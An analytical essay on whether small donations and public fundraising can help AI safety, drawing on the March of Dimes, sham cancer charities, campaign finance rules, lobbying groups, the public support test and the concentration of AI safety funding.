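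Wilson's own experiment tested whether reading about AI risk makes people more concerned, a step that comes before donating. He had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts on the dangers of AI, for about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21 per cent who were much more concerned, and about 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. A story about people gradually losing control of AI had the highest average scores, and an explanation of how AI systems can take their goals too literally had the lowest, but with so few readers the differences could easily be chance.

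Wilson concludes that public opinion is easy to influence, but the experiment can't show this. Twenty of the participants were friends and family. Everyone read one of the texts, so there was no comparison group. The survey asked people directly how the reading had affected them, so they could easily guess the answer the researcher hoped for. Wilson didn't check whether the concern lasted a week. Wilson also reports a "moderate" effect on concern, but the statistic behind this measures how much the four texts differed from one another, not how much any of them changed people's minds.

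None of the participants had a chance to donate, though offering one would have been cheap. Wilson recruited 80 of them through an online service for $125.71. For another $400, he could have given each of them $5 and let them keep it or donate some of it to an AI safety charity, after half had read about something unrelated for comparison. The result would be rough with only 80 people, but it would measure actual donations.

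## What happened in other fields that went to the public early?

Nobody has yet asked the general public for AI safety donations on a large scale, but people in other fields have asked the public for money, attention or both. Their experience gives some idea of what might happen if AI safety groups did the same.

### Polio research, paid for in dimes

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis collected small gifts from millions of Americans and relied on scientists to plan the research. It grew out of a treatment centre for polio patients in Warm Springs, Georgia, which Franklin D. Roosevelt bought in 1926 after the disease paralysed his legs. During his presidency, Democrats held dances on his birthday to raise money for the centre. According to *Polio and Prejudice* (Mawdsley, 2008), treatment costs were rising and the dances had become too political. In January 1938, Roosevelt and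 his law partner, Basil O'Connor, therefore set up the foundation as a separate, non-political charity to appeal to more donors.

That month the comedian Eddie Cantor asked the public to send in a dime each and called the appeal the March of Dimes. Time reports that the White House received 2,680,000 dimes, or $268,000, by the end of January. The 1945 campaign raised $18.9 million, according to the National Archives' *The dimes that saved lives* (2011). The newspaper notice *Leads Dimes Drive* gives the foundation's goal for 1954 as $75 million, a little under 50 cents for every American. That would be roughly $900 million in today's money, not far short of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. By one estimate, at least 100 million people had donated by 1955.

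Local volunteers did most of the collecting in a campaign that lasted about two weeks each January. A separate network of county chapters, advised by local doctors and nurses, paid for polio patients' treatment. Mawdsley describes Emma Pearl Berry, a three-year-old in Mississippi whose local chapter paid for the months she spent in hospital in 1949.

People could be very generous when a disease affected their own community. Ladies Home Journal's *Have We Won The Fight Against Polio?* (1954) describes a couple in Lexington, Kentucky, who asked their town for $45,000 towards a hospital ward after their daughter caught polio. They received about twice that in three weeks. One anonymous envelope contained ten $1,000 bills, so even here a single donor gave more than a tenth of the money.

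Donors could therefore see some of what their money did long before the research led to a vaccine. This probably mattered a great deal, because the research produced few practical results for years. In *Progress in Research on Poliomyelitis* (Weaver, 1953), Harry Weaver, the foundation's research director, told the trustees that in the first ten years the foundation had trained researchers, equipped laboratories and learned a lot about the disease, but had not found a single way of controlling it worth a serious trial. An AI safety group in the same position would have no treated children to show its donors in the meantime.

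### How scientists chose the research

From 1948, the foundation held frequent private meetings with small groups of the scientists it funded. These groups decided which questions to study, designed the experiments and looked for people willing to run them. Weaver recalls that one of their first recommendations was to run fewer experiments, each with enough animals to give a clear answer. The foundation then set up a centre that could supply laboratories with more than 20,000 monkeys a year.

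The scientists also needed to know how many types of polio virus there were, since a vaccine would have to protect against all of them. Researchers repeated the same procedure on one virus after another, seven days a week for three years, at a cost of more than $1,370,000, and found three types.

People gave money to fight polio, and scientists worked out that sorting viruses was a necessary step. Few people would have donated to an appeal for sorting viruses. The foundation also funded two bitter rivals, Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who disagreed about whether a vaccine should contain killed or live virus, according to American Heritage's *Miracle Workers* (2025). Ordinary donors had no way to settle that argument, and they didn't need to settle it to support the research.

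Large donors also helped. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, a $35,000 grant from the Sarah Scaife Foundation in 1948 allowed Salk to equip a modern virus laboratory.

### Publicity spoils one trial

The foundation's skill at publicity did damage in the early 1950s, when it paid for a trial of gamma globulin, a part of the blood rich in antibodies. Researchers injected more than 55,000 children with either gamma globulin or a placebo to see whether gamma globulin prevented paralysis. *The clinical trials on gamma globulin for polio* (Mawdsley, 2017) describes how the publicity made parents so eager that they undermined the experiment. Some took their children to more than one clinic to improve their chances of getting gamma globulin. In Texas, others asked their family doctors for extra injections, and drug suppliers promoted their own stocks. The researchers couldn't tell how many of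 the 35,000 children in the Texas trial had received these private doses.

The published results omitted these problems. The foundation announced a success and spent millions of dollars on gamma globulin for a national programme, which injected more than 220,000 children. Evidence then emerged that the injections did not work, and experts at the World Health Organization and the US Public Health Service were scathing. In December 1954, Ladies Home Journal was still telling its readers that the injections had protected children.

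So a charity with expert advisers can still mislead the public and itself. In this case, the charity learned of its error because other experts could count polio cases.

### A trial that could show success

The foundation was more careful with Salk's vaccine. It set up a separate centre at the University of Michigan to judge the results. Its advisory committee had accepted a plan to offer the vaccine to children in the second grade and compare them with children in the first and third grades. The statistician Paul Meier explains in *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever* that some health departments objected because doctors would know which children had received the vaccine, and this might affect how they diagnosed doubtful cases. They would take part only if chance decided whether each child received the vaccine or salt water, and neither the families nor the doctors knew which. The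 foundation used this stricter design in about half the areas.

*A calculated risk* (Meldrum, 1998) reports that in 1954 doctors injected 623,972 schoolchildren with polio vaccine or placebo, while more than a million others took part as a comparison group. In the trial, the vaccine was 80 to 90 per cent effective at preventing paralytic polio. By 1957, polio in the United States had fallen by 90 per cent.

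The trial depended on the public's support as well as its money. It cost more than $5 million by Meier's account and more than $7.5 million by Ladies Home Journal's, and 324,000 volunteers helped run it. American Heritage suggests that parents agreed to enrol their children partly because many of them had volunteered for the March of Dimes. The foundation also had enough money to take a large risk. Time reported that the foundation ordered $9 million of vaccine before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so that children could have it for the 1955 season if it did.

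Even for a disease as visible as polio, it took some effort to measure whether a vaccine worked. Cases fell by more than two-thirds between 1931 and 1932 without any vaccine, so a drop in the national total would have proved little. A trial also had to be large. Meier calculates that if about 50 children in 100,000 get polio in a year and a vaccine prevents half the cases, a trial with 40,000 children in each group would find about 20 cases among the unvaccinated and 10 among the vaccinated, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100,000 in each group, the expected numbers would be 50 and 25, which is much more convincing. AI safety has no equivalent test of whether it makes extinction less likely, because there is only one world and so no comparison group.

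The March of Dimes also shows that the public doesn't always give the most money to fight the largest threats. PBS reports that by 1954 the foundation was receiving nearly half of all donations to health charities, although polio was a smaller threat than tuberculosis, heart disease or cancer. Polio was frightening, unpredictable and hardest on children. AI might one day inspire similar fear, but people could just as easily become most afraid of a lesser harm from AI and donate to prevent that instead.

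### Attention without scientific support

In work for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser studied how young fields grow, partly to learn how the organization should fund research on the risks of AI. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes two fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, that sought public attention early and grew very slowly. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that would build things atom by atom.

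Cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology did little better. When the US government created a large nanotechnology programme in 2003, it mostly left out Eric Drexler, who had founded the field, and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

In both fields, the early advocates wrote for a popular audience before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of the scientists in neighbouring fields. The advocates got plenty of media coverage, which annoyed the scientists, who thought their own work deserved it more. Some scientists also wrongly suspected that the coverage had brought in a lot of money.

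The hostility was worst in cryonics. Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living things, repeatedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also kept cryonicists out of their professional societies and threatened to boycott the only company that supplied suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser took these details from a history by a cryonicist and warns that it may be biased.

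He is also "very uncertain" whether any of this held the two fields back. The simplest explanation for their slow growth is that most scientists doubted the ideas would work. In that case, scientists might have ignored both fields just as much if their advocates had been modest and avoided the press.

These cases are only weak evidence about small donations, because their advocates were mainly seeking attention, and philanthropists provided much of the money that kept the fields going. They are stronger evidence that going public early can alienate the people whose help a field needs. Muehlhauser chose them partly because they seemed similar to AI risk research in mid-2016. They are less similar now that AI safety has a large body of experiments and staff inside the leading AI companies. Still, a campaign that tells AI researchers they are going to kill everyone could easily make enemies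 of them.

### Success with and without the public

Broad support seems to have helped animal advocacy. Muehlhauser found that most animal welfare organisations had relied on their members and fairly small donors, much as environmental groups did. Animals can't pay for their own protection, and people who donate to protect them usually get nothing material in return. Longtermists face a similar difficulty, since future generations can't pay for protection either.

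In 2008, California voters passed a ballot measure that banned narrow crates for pregnant pigs and veal calves. Its supporters had also wanted to ban small cages for hens, but regulators decided it allowed somewhat larger cages. The Humane Society of the United States then announced a similar measure in Michigan. The state's farm producers lobbied for a ban themselves to avoid an expensive campaign, on a slower timetable than a public vote would probably have set. The threat of votes in Colorado and Ohio also won concessions.

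A billionaire could have paid for the advertising in these campaigns, but the producers gave in because they thought ordinary people might vote against them. Animal advocates could also show people the problem on film, which isn't possible for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. In 2008, the Humane Society filmed workers mistreating cows at a slaughterhouse. The footage led to the plant's closure and the largest meat recall in American history, and federal enforcement actions rose from about five a year to 100.

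Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine, grew without mass support. Muehlhauser estimates that foundations and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 per cent of schools did.

Many doctors resented the bioethicists, who succeeded anyway. Doctors had neglected bioethics, and when courts and government commissions needed advice on it, the bioethicists were ready to give it. So hostility from an established profession doesn't always hold a field back, and is less likely to if the profession has left important work undone.

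### Four sham cancer charities

Not every charity that asked the public to help fight a disease was like the March of Dimes. In May 2015, the Federal Trade Commission, all 50 states and the District of Columbia sued Cancer Fund of America, Cancer Support Services, Children's Cancer Fund of America and the Breast Cancer Society, alleging that they had cheated donors out of more than $187 million. Business Record's *Lawsuit* (2015) dates the alleged fraud to 2008 to 2012, which works out to roughly $40 million a year. That is about the most that small donors could have given to catastrophic-risk work through the main giving organisations in 2025.

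ICPEN's *FTC and Law Enforcement Partners Charge Four Sham Cancer Charities with Defrauding* says the charities told people their money would pay for medicine, hospice care and rides to chemotherapy. The authorities alleged that most of it went to the people running the charities, their friends and relatives, and paid fundraisers, who often received 85 per cent or more. If a fundraiser keeps $85 out of $100, even an honest charity has only $15 for patients. According to CBS News' *Cancer charity scams accused of bilking $187M from consumers*, South Carolina's secretary of state, Mark Hammond, complained that some of the charities had promised to send children with cancer to Disney World and had gone there themselves.

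Small donors did not catch the grifters, although the information was available. CharityWatch's *FTC, D.C. and all 50 States Take Action Against F Rated Cancer* (2015) notes that the watchdog had consistently given all four charities an F. Rides to chemotherapy are also easy to count, unlike progress in AI safety, but a count only helps donors who ask for it.

The case isn't evidence of how common fraud is, though, because it leaves out the honest cancer charities. It also isn't evidence that collecting small gifts was the problem, since the March of Dimes raised far more that way and O'Connor, who ran it, took no salary.

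### Why a few cases can't settle it

The polio foundation had checkable results, scientists to guide its research spending, and a good reputation among the researchers it needed. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology began with no convincing results and soon antagonized the relevant scientists. At the sham cancer charities, the people who controlled the money were accused of misusing it. So checkable results, expert control of spending, and a good reputation among scientists all seem to matter.

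It is much harder to tell which of them matters most. The polio foundation had all three, so we can't tell from its success whether two would have been enough. AI safety donors can leave the spending to experts, and the field has gained some scientific standing, but nobody can measure how much it reduces the main danger. None of the publicly funded cases here had quite that combination. Bioethics may come closest, since nobody can easily measure whether it made medicine more ethical, but its money came from a few large funders.

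The choice of cases is also biased. Muehlhauser picked his partly because they resembled AI risk research and had good sources, and he investigated most of them quickly. The polio foundation is famous because it helped produce a vaccine. A charity that raised small donations for 20 years without discovering anything would probably have attracted few historians. Karnofsky's examples of the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill have the same weakness. Fraud is more likely to become known when prosecutors bring a case, so waste that was never prosecuted is missing too.

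Luck and circumstances matter as well. The polio foundation had a founder in the White House, and its appeals were about a disease that parents feared every summer. Muehlhauser quotes Steven Teles, a historian of the conservative legal movement, who warns against making "carbon copies" of another movement's organisations because the successful ones responded to particular problems of their time.

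A better test would start with every charity that asked the American public for research money in, say, the 1940s, and follow each for 30 years. It would include the forgotten charities, and it could compare charities that let scientists control the spending with those that did not.

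## What can a small gift do that a large one cannot?

Someone who gives $100 to an AI safety group in 2026, unlike the people who sent dimes to fight polio, has good reason to wonder whether a billionaire would have paid for the research anyway. The counterfactual value of a gift is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, including what other funders would have paid. If Coefficient Giving was going to cover the group's whole budget, the $100 may only leave Coefficient with an extra $100.

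### When a larger funder would have paid anyway

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in 2021 that small donations still mattered. By then, rich people had committed about $50 billion to effective altruist causes, and some members of the movement doubted that their own donations made a difference. Todd used the example of a research centre at Berkeley that had recently received $11 million from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called. If someone gives the centre another $1,000, it may spend $1,000 more, which should do about as much good as the last $1,000 of the big grant. Or Open Philanthropy may give the centre $1,000 less next time and spend that money on its next-best option. Effective altruists call this "funging". Either way, Todd argued, the small donor does roughly as much good per dollar as a foundation with a full-time research staff.

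A "red team" reply on the same forum, written to look for weaknesses, pointed out that this depends on how the large funder behaves. A funder with a fixed yearly budget will spend the $1,000 on something else. A funder that pays for everything above a certain standard will keep it, because it has already funded whatever qualifies. So will a funder with plenty of money but too few staff to assess more projects, which the red team thought was the most realistic case. Todd himself estimated that the movement was giving away only about 1 per cent of its wealth a year. The red team also asked why a donor should think a project is any good if Open Philanthropy hasn't funded it, and why they should add to the funding if it has.

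Todd answered with a rough model in which the first $1 billion spent on making AI safe does 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does 100 and the next $100 billion does 10. Donors with $10 billion pay for all of the best work and most of the next tier, and average 190 units per dollar. If small donors add $1 million, it buys 100 units per dollar, which is below the average but the same as the last million the large donors spent. Todd also expected large funders to spend what they were holding back once they found better projects, so a small gift would still add to the total eventually spent.

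This works only if the money is spent while it can still help. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within ten years should put little value on dollars that sit in an account for 20 years. The red team's description fits AI safety better now than it did in 2021, because Coefficient's own staff describe tens of billions of dollars waiting for somebody to vet projects. Money that a small donor frees up would have to wait as well.

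The red team advised spending less effort on earning money to donate and more on starting risky, ambitious projects. Todd largely agreed. Using figures he admitted were made up, he put earning to give in the 98th percentile of useful things a person might do, and the best direct work above the 99.5th. But this argument was about careers, so it doesn't apply to a nurse deciding whether to donate a spare $200.

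### What another $100 billion would buy

In a 2021 discussion with the managers of an effective altruist fund, one manager guessed that a new donor with $100 billion would raise the total value of longtermist work by only about 20 per cent. That guess assumed the donor would try unusual things; a colleague suggested buying a majority of an AI company or spending tens of billions of dollars on computing power. The manager expected more grants of the usual kind to add much less. When hesitating over a grant, the manager usually worried that it might do damage, and seldom that it wasn't worth the money.

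Another participant offered a formula:

value = funding^0.2 × talent^0.6

Doubling funding from $100 billion to $200 billion multiplies value by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15 per cent, while doubling talent increases value by about 52 per cent. In this formula, an extra dollar always does some good, but only a fifth as much as the average dollar already there.

The same manager thought that promoting effective giving was close to a complete waste of time for longtermists, partly because most people would end up giving to worse projects. A colleague mildly disagreed, and thought fundraising could help a little if it brought in new money and sent it to places as good as Open Philanthropy's last grant.

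The FTX fortune, which Todd had counted as future funding for the movement, vanished in 2022. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety this year, about twice what Todd thought the whole movement gave to all causes in 2021. Wealth on the scale of that hypothetical $100 billion may soon come from people at AI companies. People still seem to be in short supply, especially those who can judge projects, so the guess that money was not the main constraint has held up fairly well for research.

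It holds up less well for politics, where the law stops rich people from giving some recipients as much as they would like.

### Candidates for office

An American may give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 per election in 2025–26, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The primary and the general election count separately, so the combined limit is $7,000 (Inside Political Law, *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026*, 2025). A campaign that wants $1 million from individuals therefore needs at least 143 donors, or at least 286 if it needs all the money for the primary.

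A billionaire can still give any amount to a super PAC, a committee that campaigns for or against candidates but is not allowed to coordinate with them. Candidates prefer direct gifts. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* explains that a campaign can spend direct gifts on staff, rallies and whatever message it thinks will work, while a super PAC can spend only on its own advertising and advocacy, and may embarrass the candidate it supports.

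Alex Bores and Scott Wiener received more in direct gifts from Anthropic's employees than any other candidates. Bores, a New York state legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. Wiener, a California state senator, led the effort to pass a similar law there. Both entered races for Congress in October 2025, two days apart, and the same forum writer posted an appeal for each.

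The earlier of these, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, estimated the effect of a donation in unusual detail. It put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6 per cent, and the cost of winning one more vote at $300. On those figures, $300,000 would raise his chance of victory by 1.6 percentage points, or one point for about $188,000. It estimated that money given on the day of the launch was worth 2.5 times as much, because a large opening total attracts endorsements. After an adjustment in case the gifts provoked the other side into spending more, the cost came to about $85,000 per percentage point. A person who gave the full $7,000 that day would have had roughly a one in 1,200 chance of deciding the election.

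The writer estimated the value of a victory by multiplying several guesses. Wise decisions by the US government might lower the chance of existential catastrophe by 5 percentage points compared with unwise ones. Congress accounted for perhaps a tenth of that, and Bores might make Congress 2 per cent better on AI. The writer then doubled the result to allow for any higher office Bores might reach later, which gives a reduction in risk of 1 in 5,000.

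The table shows what employees of two AI companies gave the candidates directly between January 2025 and June 2026, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

| | Alex Bores | Scott Wiener |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees | $254,000 from 45 people | $200,000 from 34 people |
| OpenAI employees | $86,000 from 16 people | $93,000 from 17 people |
| Result | Lost the June primary | Won in November |

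Donors in each of the four groups gave an average of between $5,400 and $5,900, so they were small donors only in comparison with those who fund super PACs. A contribution limit caps a billionaire's gift at $7,000, but it doesn't increase what a $50 gift can achieve. Campaigns also don't have to name people who give less than $200 in total, so the public filings may omit some smaller supporters.

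Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who led by 39 per cent to 35 with 85 per cent of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). A four-point gap is more than 1,000 votes in any contest with over 25,000 voters, which is too wide for a few more donations to have reversed. Direct gifts were also a small part of the money in the race. According to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), super PACs on the side of AI safety spent $19 million for Bores, and an industry group spent $8 million against him. The $340,000 from AI company staff was less than 2 per cent of what the super PACs supporting him spent.

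Lasher then promised to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation. A promise is weaker evidence than a record of regulating AI, but if he means it, electing Bores would have changed less than the appeal assumed, because the value of electing a candidate depends on who would have won otherwise.

Wiener's opponent, Connie Chan, conceded the day after the election (Los Angeles Times, *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*, 2026). With a little over half the vote counted, Wiener led by 55 per cent to 44 (KTVU, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). He won even though Nancy Pelosi, who had held the seat for nearly 40 years, had endorsed Chan. It is hard to say how much difference the AI donors made, since he was already one of the best-known legislators in the state. The person who wrote the two appeals had thought Bores the slightly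 better bet.

Political gifts have drawbacks that other gifts don't. They are public record, and the Bores appeal warned that the current administration might hold a gift to a Democrat against someone applying for a federal job. It advised most AI safety researchers with no recent history of such gifts not to give a small sum like $250, since it would hurt their careers more than it would help the campaign. Foreigners without permanent residence can't give. However, a donor who gave $7,000 was due half of it back when Bores lost the primary, after the money had already helped the campaign look strong.

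### Groups that lobby

American nonprofits that work on AI mostly take one of two legal forms, named after paragraphs of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is an ordinary charity. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit and do some election work, but gifts to it are not deductible.

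A 2026 forum essay urged individual donors to move their money from research charities to 501(c)(4) groups. It argued that research already has more money than grantmakers can hand out, while big foundations mostly avoid political groups for legal and reputational reasons. According to the essay, the AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the biggest 501(c)(4) devoted to AI safety spent $310,000.

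The essay suggested comparing gifts by what they cost the donor. Someone who deducts donations and pays tax at 35 per cent gives up $650 to send a charity $1,000. A lobbying group gets only $650 for the same personal cost, so it has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. Most small donors don't itemise their deductions, so they lose little or nothing by giving to the lobbying group instead. People with shares that have risen in value can also avoid capital gains tax by giving the shares to a 501(c)(4), according to a correction to Transformer's article on campaign gifts.

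One reader replied that the important difference is between research and advocacy. Several advocacy groups, including MIRI and PauseAI US, are ordinary charities that can take tax-deductible gifts. The essay's author agreed, but thought the legal form still mattered because a donor can use it to judge who else is likely to fund a group.

The contrast in spending quickly became outdated. Public First Action, itself a 501(c)(4), had raised more than $80 million by the middle of 2026. The law also doesn't limit the size of a gift to such a group, so a billionaire giving personal money can do everything a small donor can. Individuals have an advantage over foundations here, whether or not they are rich.

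A small gift may still help show support. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* notes that the Secure AI Project, which works on legislation, wants more individual donors "at any amount" to show that it has a broader base. Because a 501(c)(4) need not disclose its donors, the group would have to publicise the number itself. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs from people it did not name. The same secrecy makes these groups a safer choice for someone who fears losing a job over a campaign gift.

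Small donors did not save the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong safety laws. In 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, told readers of an effective altruist forum that its traditional funders had declined to keep supporting it and that it would have to shut down within 30 days unless others funded it. It stopped most of its work that June for lack of money.

Larger funders had refused, so small gifts did not replace money they would have given anyway, and by that measure the counterfactual value of each gift was high. But an organisation that needs a certain sum to stay open may get little from half of it, and a donor could not know whether enough other people would give. A small donor who gives after specialists have declined is also betting that the specialists were wrong, and these refusals were hard to interpret. In one later account, both hiring mistakes at the centre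 and funders who asked too much of advocacy groups were to blame.

### Staying a public charity

Small gifts can also help an ordinary charity keep its status under American tax law as a public charity rather than a private foundation. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test* describes private foundations as funded mainly by one or a few sources. Private foundations face extra taxes, more reporting and a ban on some transactions, because the law aims to stop wealthy founders from misusing them.

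Many charities avoid this by showing that at least a third of their support comes from the public. The US Internal Revenue Service's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025) explain how to calculate that share. The charity adds up its support over five years. It counts each private donor's gifts as public support only up to 2 per cent of that total, and treats close relatives as one donor. Money from governments and from other publicly supported charities counts in full.

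Suppose a charity receives $1 million over five years, with $900,000 from one private foundation and $100,000 from 500 people who gave $200 each. The foundation's money counts as public support only up to 2 per cent of the total, or $20,000, while the small gifts count in full. The charity's public support is therefore $120,000, or 12 per cent, and it fails the one-third test.

It may still qualify. According to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, a charity with more than 10 per cent public support can keep its status if the facts and circumstances show that the public really supports it. The IRS considers whether the charity continually asks the public for money, whether its board represents broad interests and whether its work benefits people in general. A public appeal would therefore count in this charity's favour even if it raised little.

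To pass the one-third test outright while keeping the $900,000, the charity would need about $411,000 in small gifts, four times what it has. Near the threshold, each dollar from small donors lets the charity accept about $2.20 from the foundation and still pass, so it is worth more than its face value.

But a charity can pass the test without many supporters. If seventeen unrelated people gave equal shares of the $1 million, each gift would count for 2 per cent, making 34 per cent in all. A grant from a pooled fund that is itself publicly supported would normally count in full. New charities don't have to pass the test in their first five years, and universities don't have to pass it at all, so a good deal of AI safety research is unaffected. Where the test does matter, a charity might rather look for another dozen rich donors than for 2,000 ordinary ones.

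### Projects that large funders miss

Todd and the red team agreed that small donors can sometimes do better than a foundation by funding things it can't easily consider. For example, a large funder has too little staff time to consider a $3,000 request, however good, while a friend who already knows the applicant can decide quickly.

Todd suggested helping acquaintances to change career, study or test an idea, and encouraged people with $100,000 or more a year to specialise in such gifts. Someone with less could enter a donor lottery, in which one winner decides where all the money goes. The red team also suggested funding projects that would embarrass a famous donor or that carry a modest risk of going badly. It half-seriously advised people to look harder at a gift if they would be ashamed for their parents or employer to hear about it.

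That advice is risky in a field where a project can do harm, because small donors don't need a committee's approval to fund an unusual project, whether it is good or bad. If 20 donors judge a harmful project independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 88 per cent.

It also helps insiders far more than it helps the general public. Most people have never met anyone who wants three months' rent to study how AI systems deceive. A donor who went looking for such people after seeing an advertisement would mostly find those who are best at promoting themselves, which brings back the problem of grifters.

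### Giving before the new money arrives

The value of a small gift also depends on when it is given. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors* that people who share his priorities should give sooner than they had planned, because Anthropic's staff might soon have billions of dollars to donate.

Kaufman imagined a charity that would get $1 million from other people this year and $10 million the next. A donor has $200,000 and can split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. Giving the second $100,000 now raises this year's budget by 9 per cent, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, while giving it next year raises that year's budget by 1 per cent. Early money can also pay for the hiring and planning a group needs before it can use a larger sum well. Kaufman wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund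 it.

He acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, or that its staff might have to wait years to sell their shares or might want to fund different things. He still acted on the argument. He and his wife had given away half their income since 2014, and in 2025 they drew on savings to give 81 per cent.

By the estimates given earlier, the main funders' AI safety money grew by a factor of about 3.6 from 2025 to 2026, well short of the tenfold increase in Kaufman's example. If a 1 per cent increase in the field's budget does the same amount of good in either year, a dollar given in 2025 did about three and a half times as much good as one given in 2026. But this is an average across the field. A gift to a small lobbying group that gets none of the new money does as much good as it did before, because the group is just as short of funds.

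Kaufman's argument suits a person who already has savings and knows where to send them, but it is less encouraging for a public fundraising campaign. The March of Dimes took seven years to grow about seventyfold. An AI safety campaign that began in 2027 and grew at the same pace would not have grown that much until 2034.

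## Does the field need many donors to stay independent?

A $200 gift adds almost nothing to a field in which one funder expects to commit more than $1 billion this year. But thousands of such gifts could help a single group survive a quarrel with its largest funder. A charity with only one funder tends to share that funder's mistakes, has a reason not to annoy it, and can lose its whole budget in a week.

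### One funder's blind spots

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on its view that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and that it was still catching up in 2025. The smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for some of that research in the meantime.

Coefficient also likes some work that its main funder, Good Ventures, won't pay for. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. For example, Coefficient says some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. It says it can usually point other donors to grants that do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. If so, one couple's preferences are leaving some very good projects short of money. But the estimate is Coefficient's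 own, and it appears in a pitch to large donors.

In policy work, it also matters who the donors are. A right-of-centre group benefits from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European ones. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group wants at most half its budget from Good Ventures, each extra dollar from somebody else lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

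Oliver Habryka made a much harsher version of the complaint in an online discussion in 2024. He said he could not think of anyone he credited with creating or shaping the field who could still get money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). Those he thought could not included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI, his own organisation Lightcone and, he guessed, Redwood Research. He blamed fear of bad publicity and Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party, which he thought ruled out funding for policy groups even slightly right of centre.

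Habryka had lost funding himself, so he was not neutral. He also limited his claim to funding for the work that these people thought most important, and he accepted that Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, two other early researchers, could probably get it. One person replied that the claim was obviously false, because many early researchers now worked for AI companies or governments and didn't need grants. Another pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given Bostrom's institute at Oxford £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Habryka answered that he was describing a change since then.

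Some of his guesses have proved wrong. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025 (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), and Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million soon afterwards. But Coefficient's 2025 post partly supports him on conservative groups.

It is harder to tell whether grantees keep quiet to protect their funding, since there is no record of what people decided not to write. Habryka thought that Open Philanthropy never told anyone what to say, but gave less and less to people who didn't act on its hints. Another participant described a culture of checking with others before saying anything in public. The person who started the discussion suspected that many people agreed but were afraid to say so, and then stayed off the website for three days because they worried that people would be angry. These are only impressions,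 and everyone who offered them had themselves criticised the funder openly.

### When the money disappears

The FTX Future Fund had committed about $160 million across all its causes by September 2022. Two months later, FTX went bankrupt. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and nonprofits lost money they had counted on.

Charities could also lose money they had already received, because FTX had been stealing from its customers and its bankruptcy estate could try to recover what it had given away. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay back about $27 million. Protos' *Amazon’s $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF* describes a smaller case involving METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's predecessor had received $1.25 million from FTX's foundation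 four months before the collapse. METR returned the money in 2024, saying it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

A charity doesn't need thousands of donors to protect itself against a funder withdrawing. Suppose each funder has a 10 per cent chance of stopping in any given year. A charity with one funder then has a 10 per cent chance of losing all its funding that year. If it has ten equal funders who stop for unrelated reasons, its chance of losing at least half its funding in a year is about 0.16 per cent.

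The calculation fails if the funders stop giving for the same reason. Ten donors who all hold cryptocurrency, or who all own shares in AI companies, may become poorer in the same month.

### Fortunes made from AI

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that people and institutions made rich by OpenAI and Anthropic had about $370 billion set aside for philanthropy (*The third wave of American philanthropy*, 2026). About $220 billion of this was the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, at a company valuation of $850 billion. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Ransohoff valued that pledge at about $90 billion, assuming they owned 13 per cent of a company worth $900 billion. The remaining $60 billion came from Anthropic's employees.

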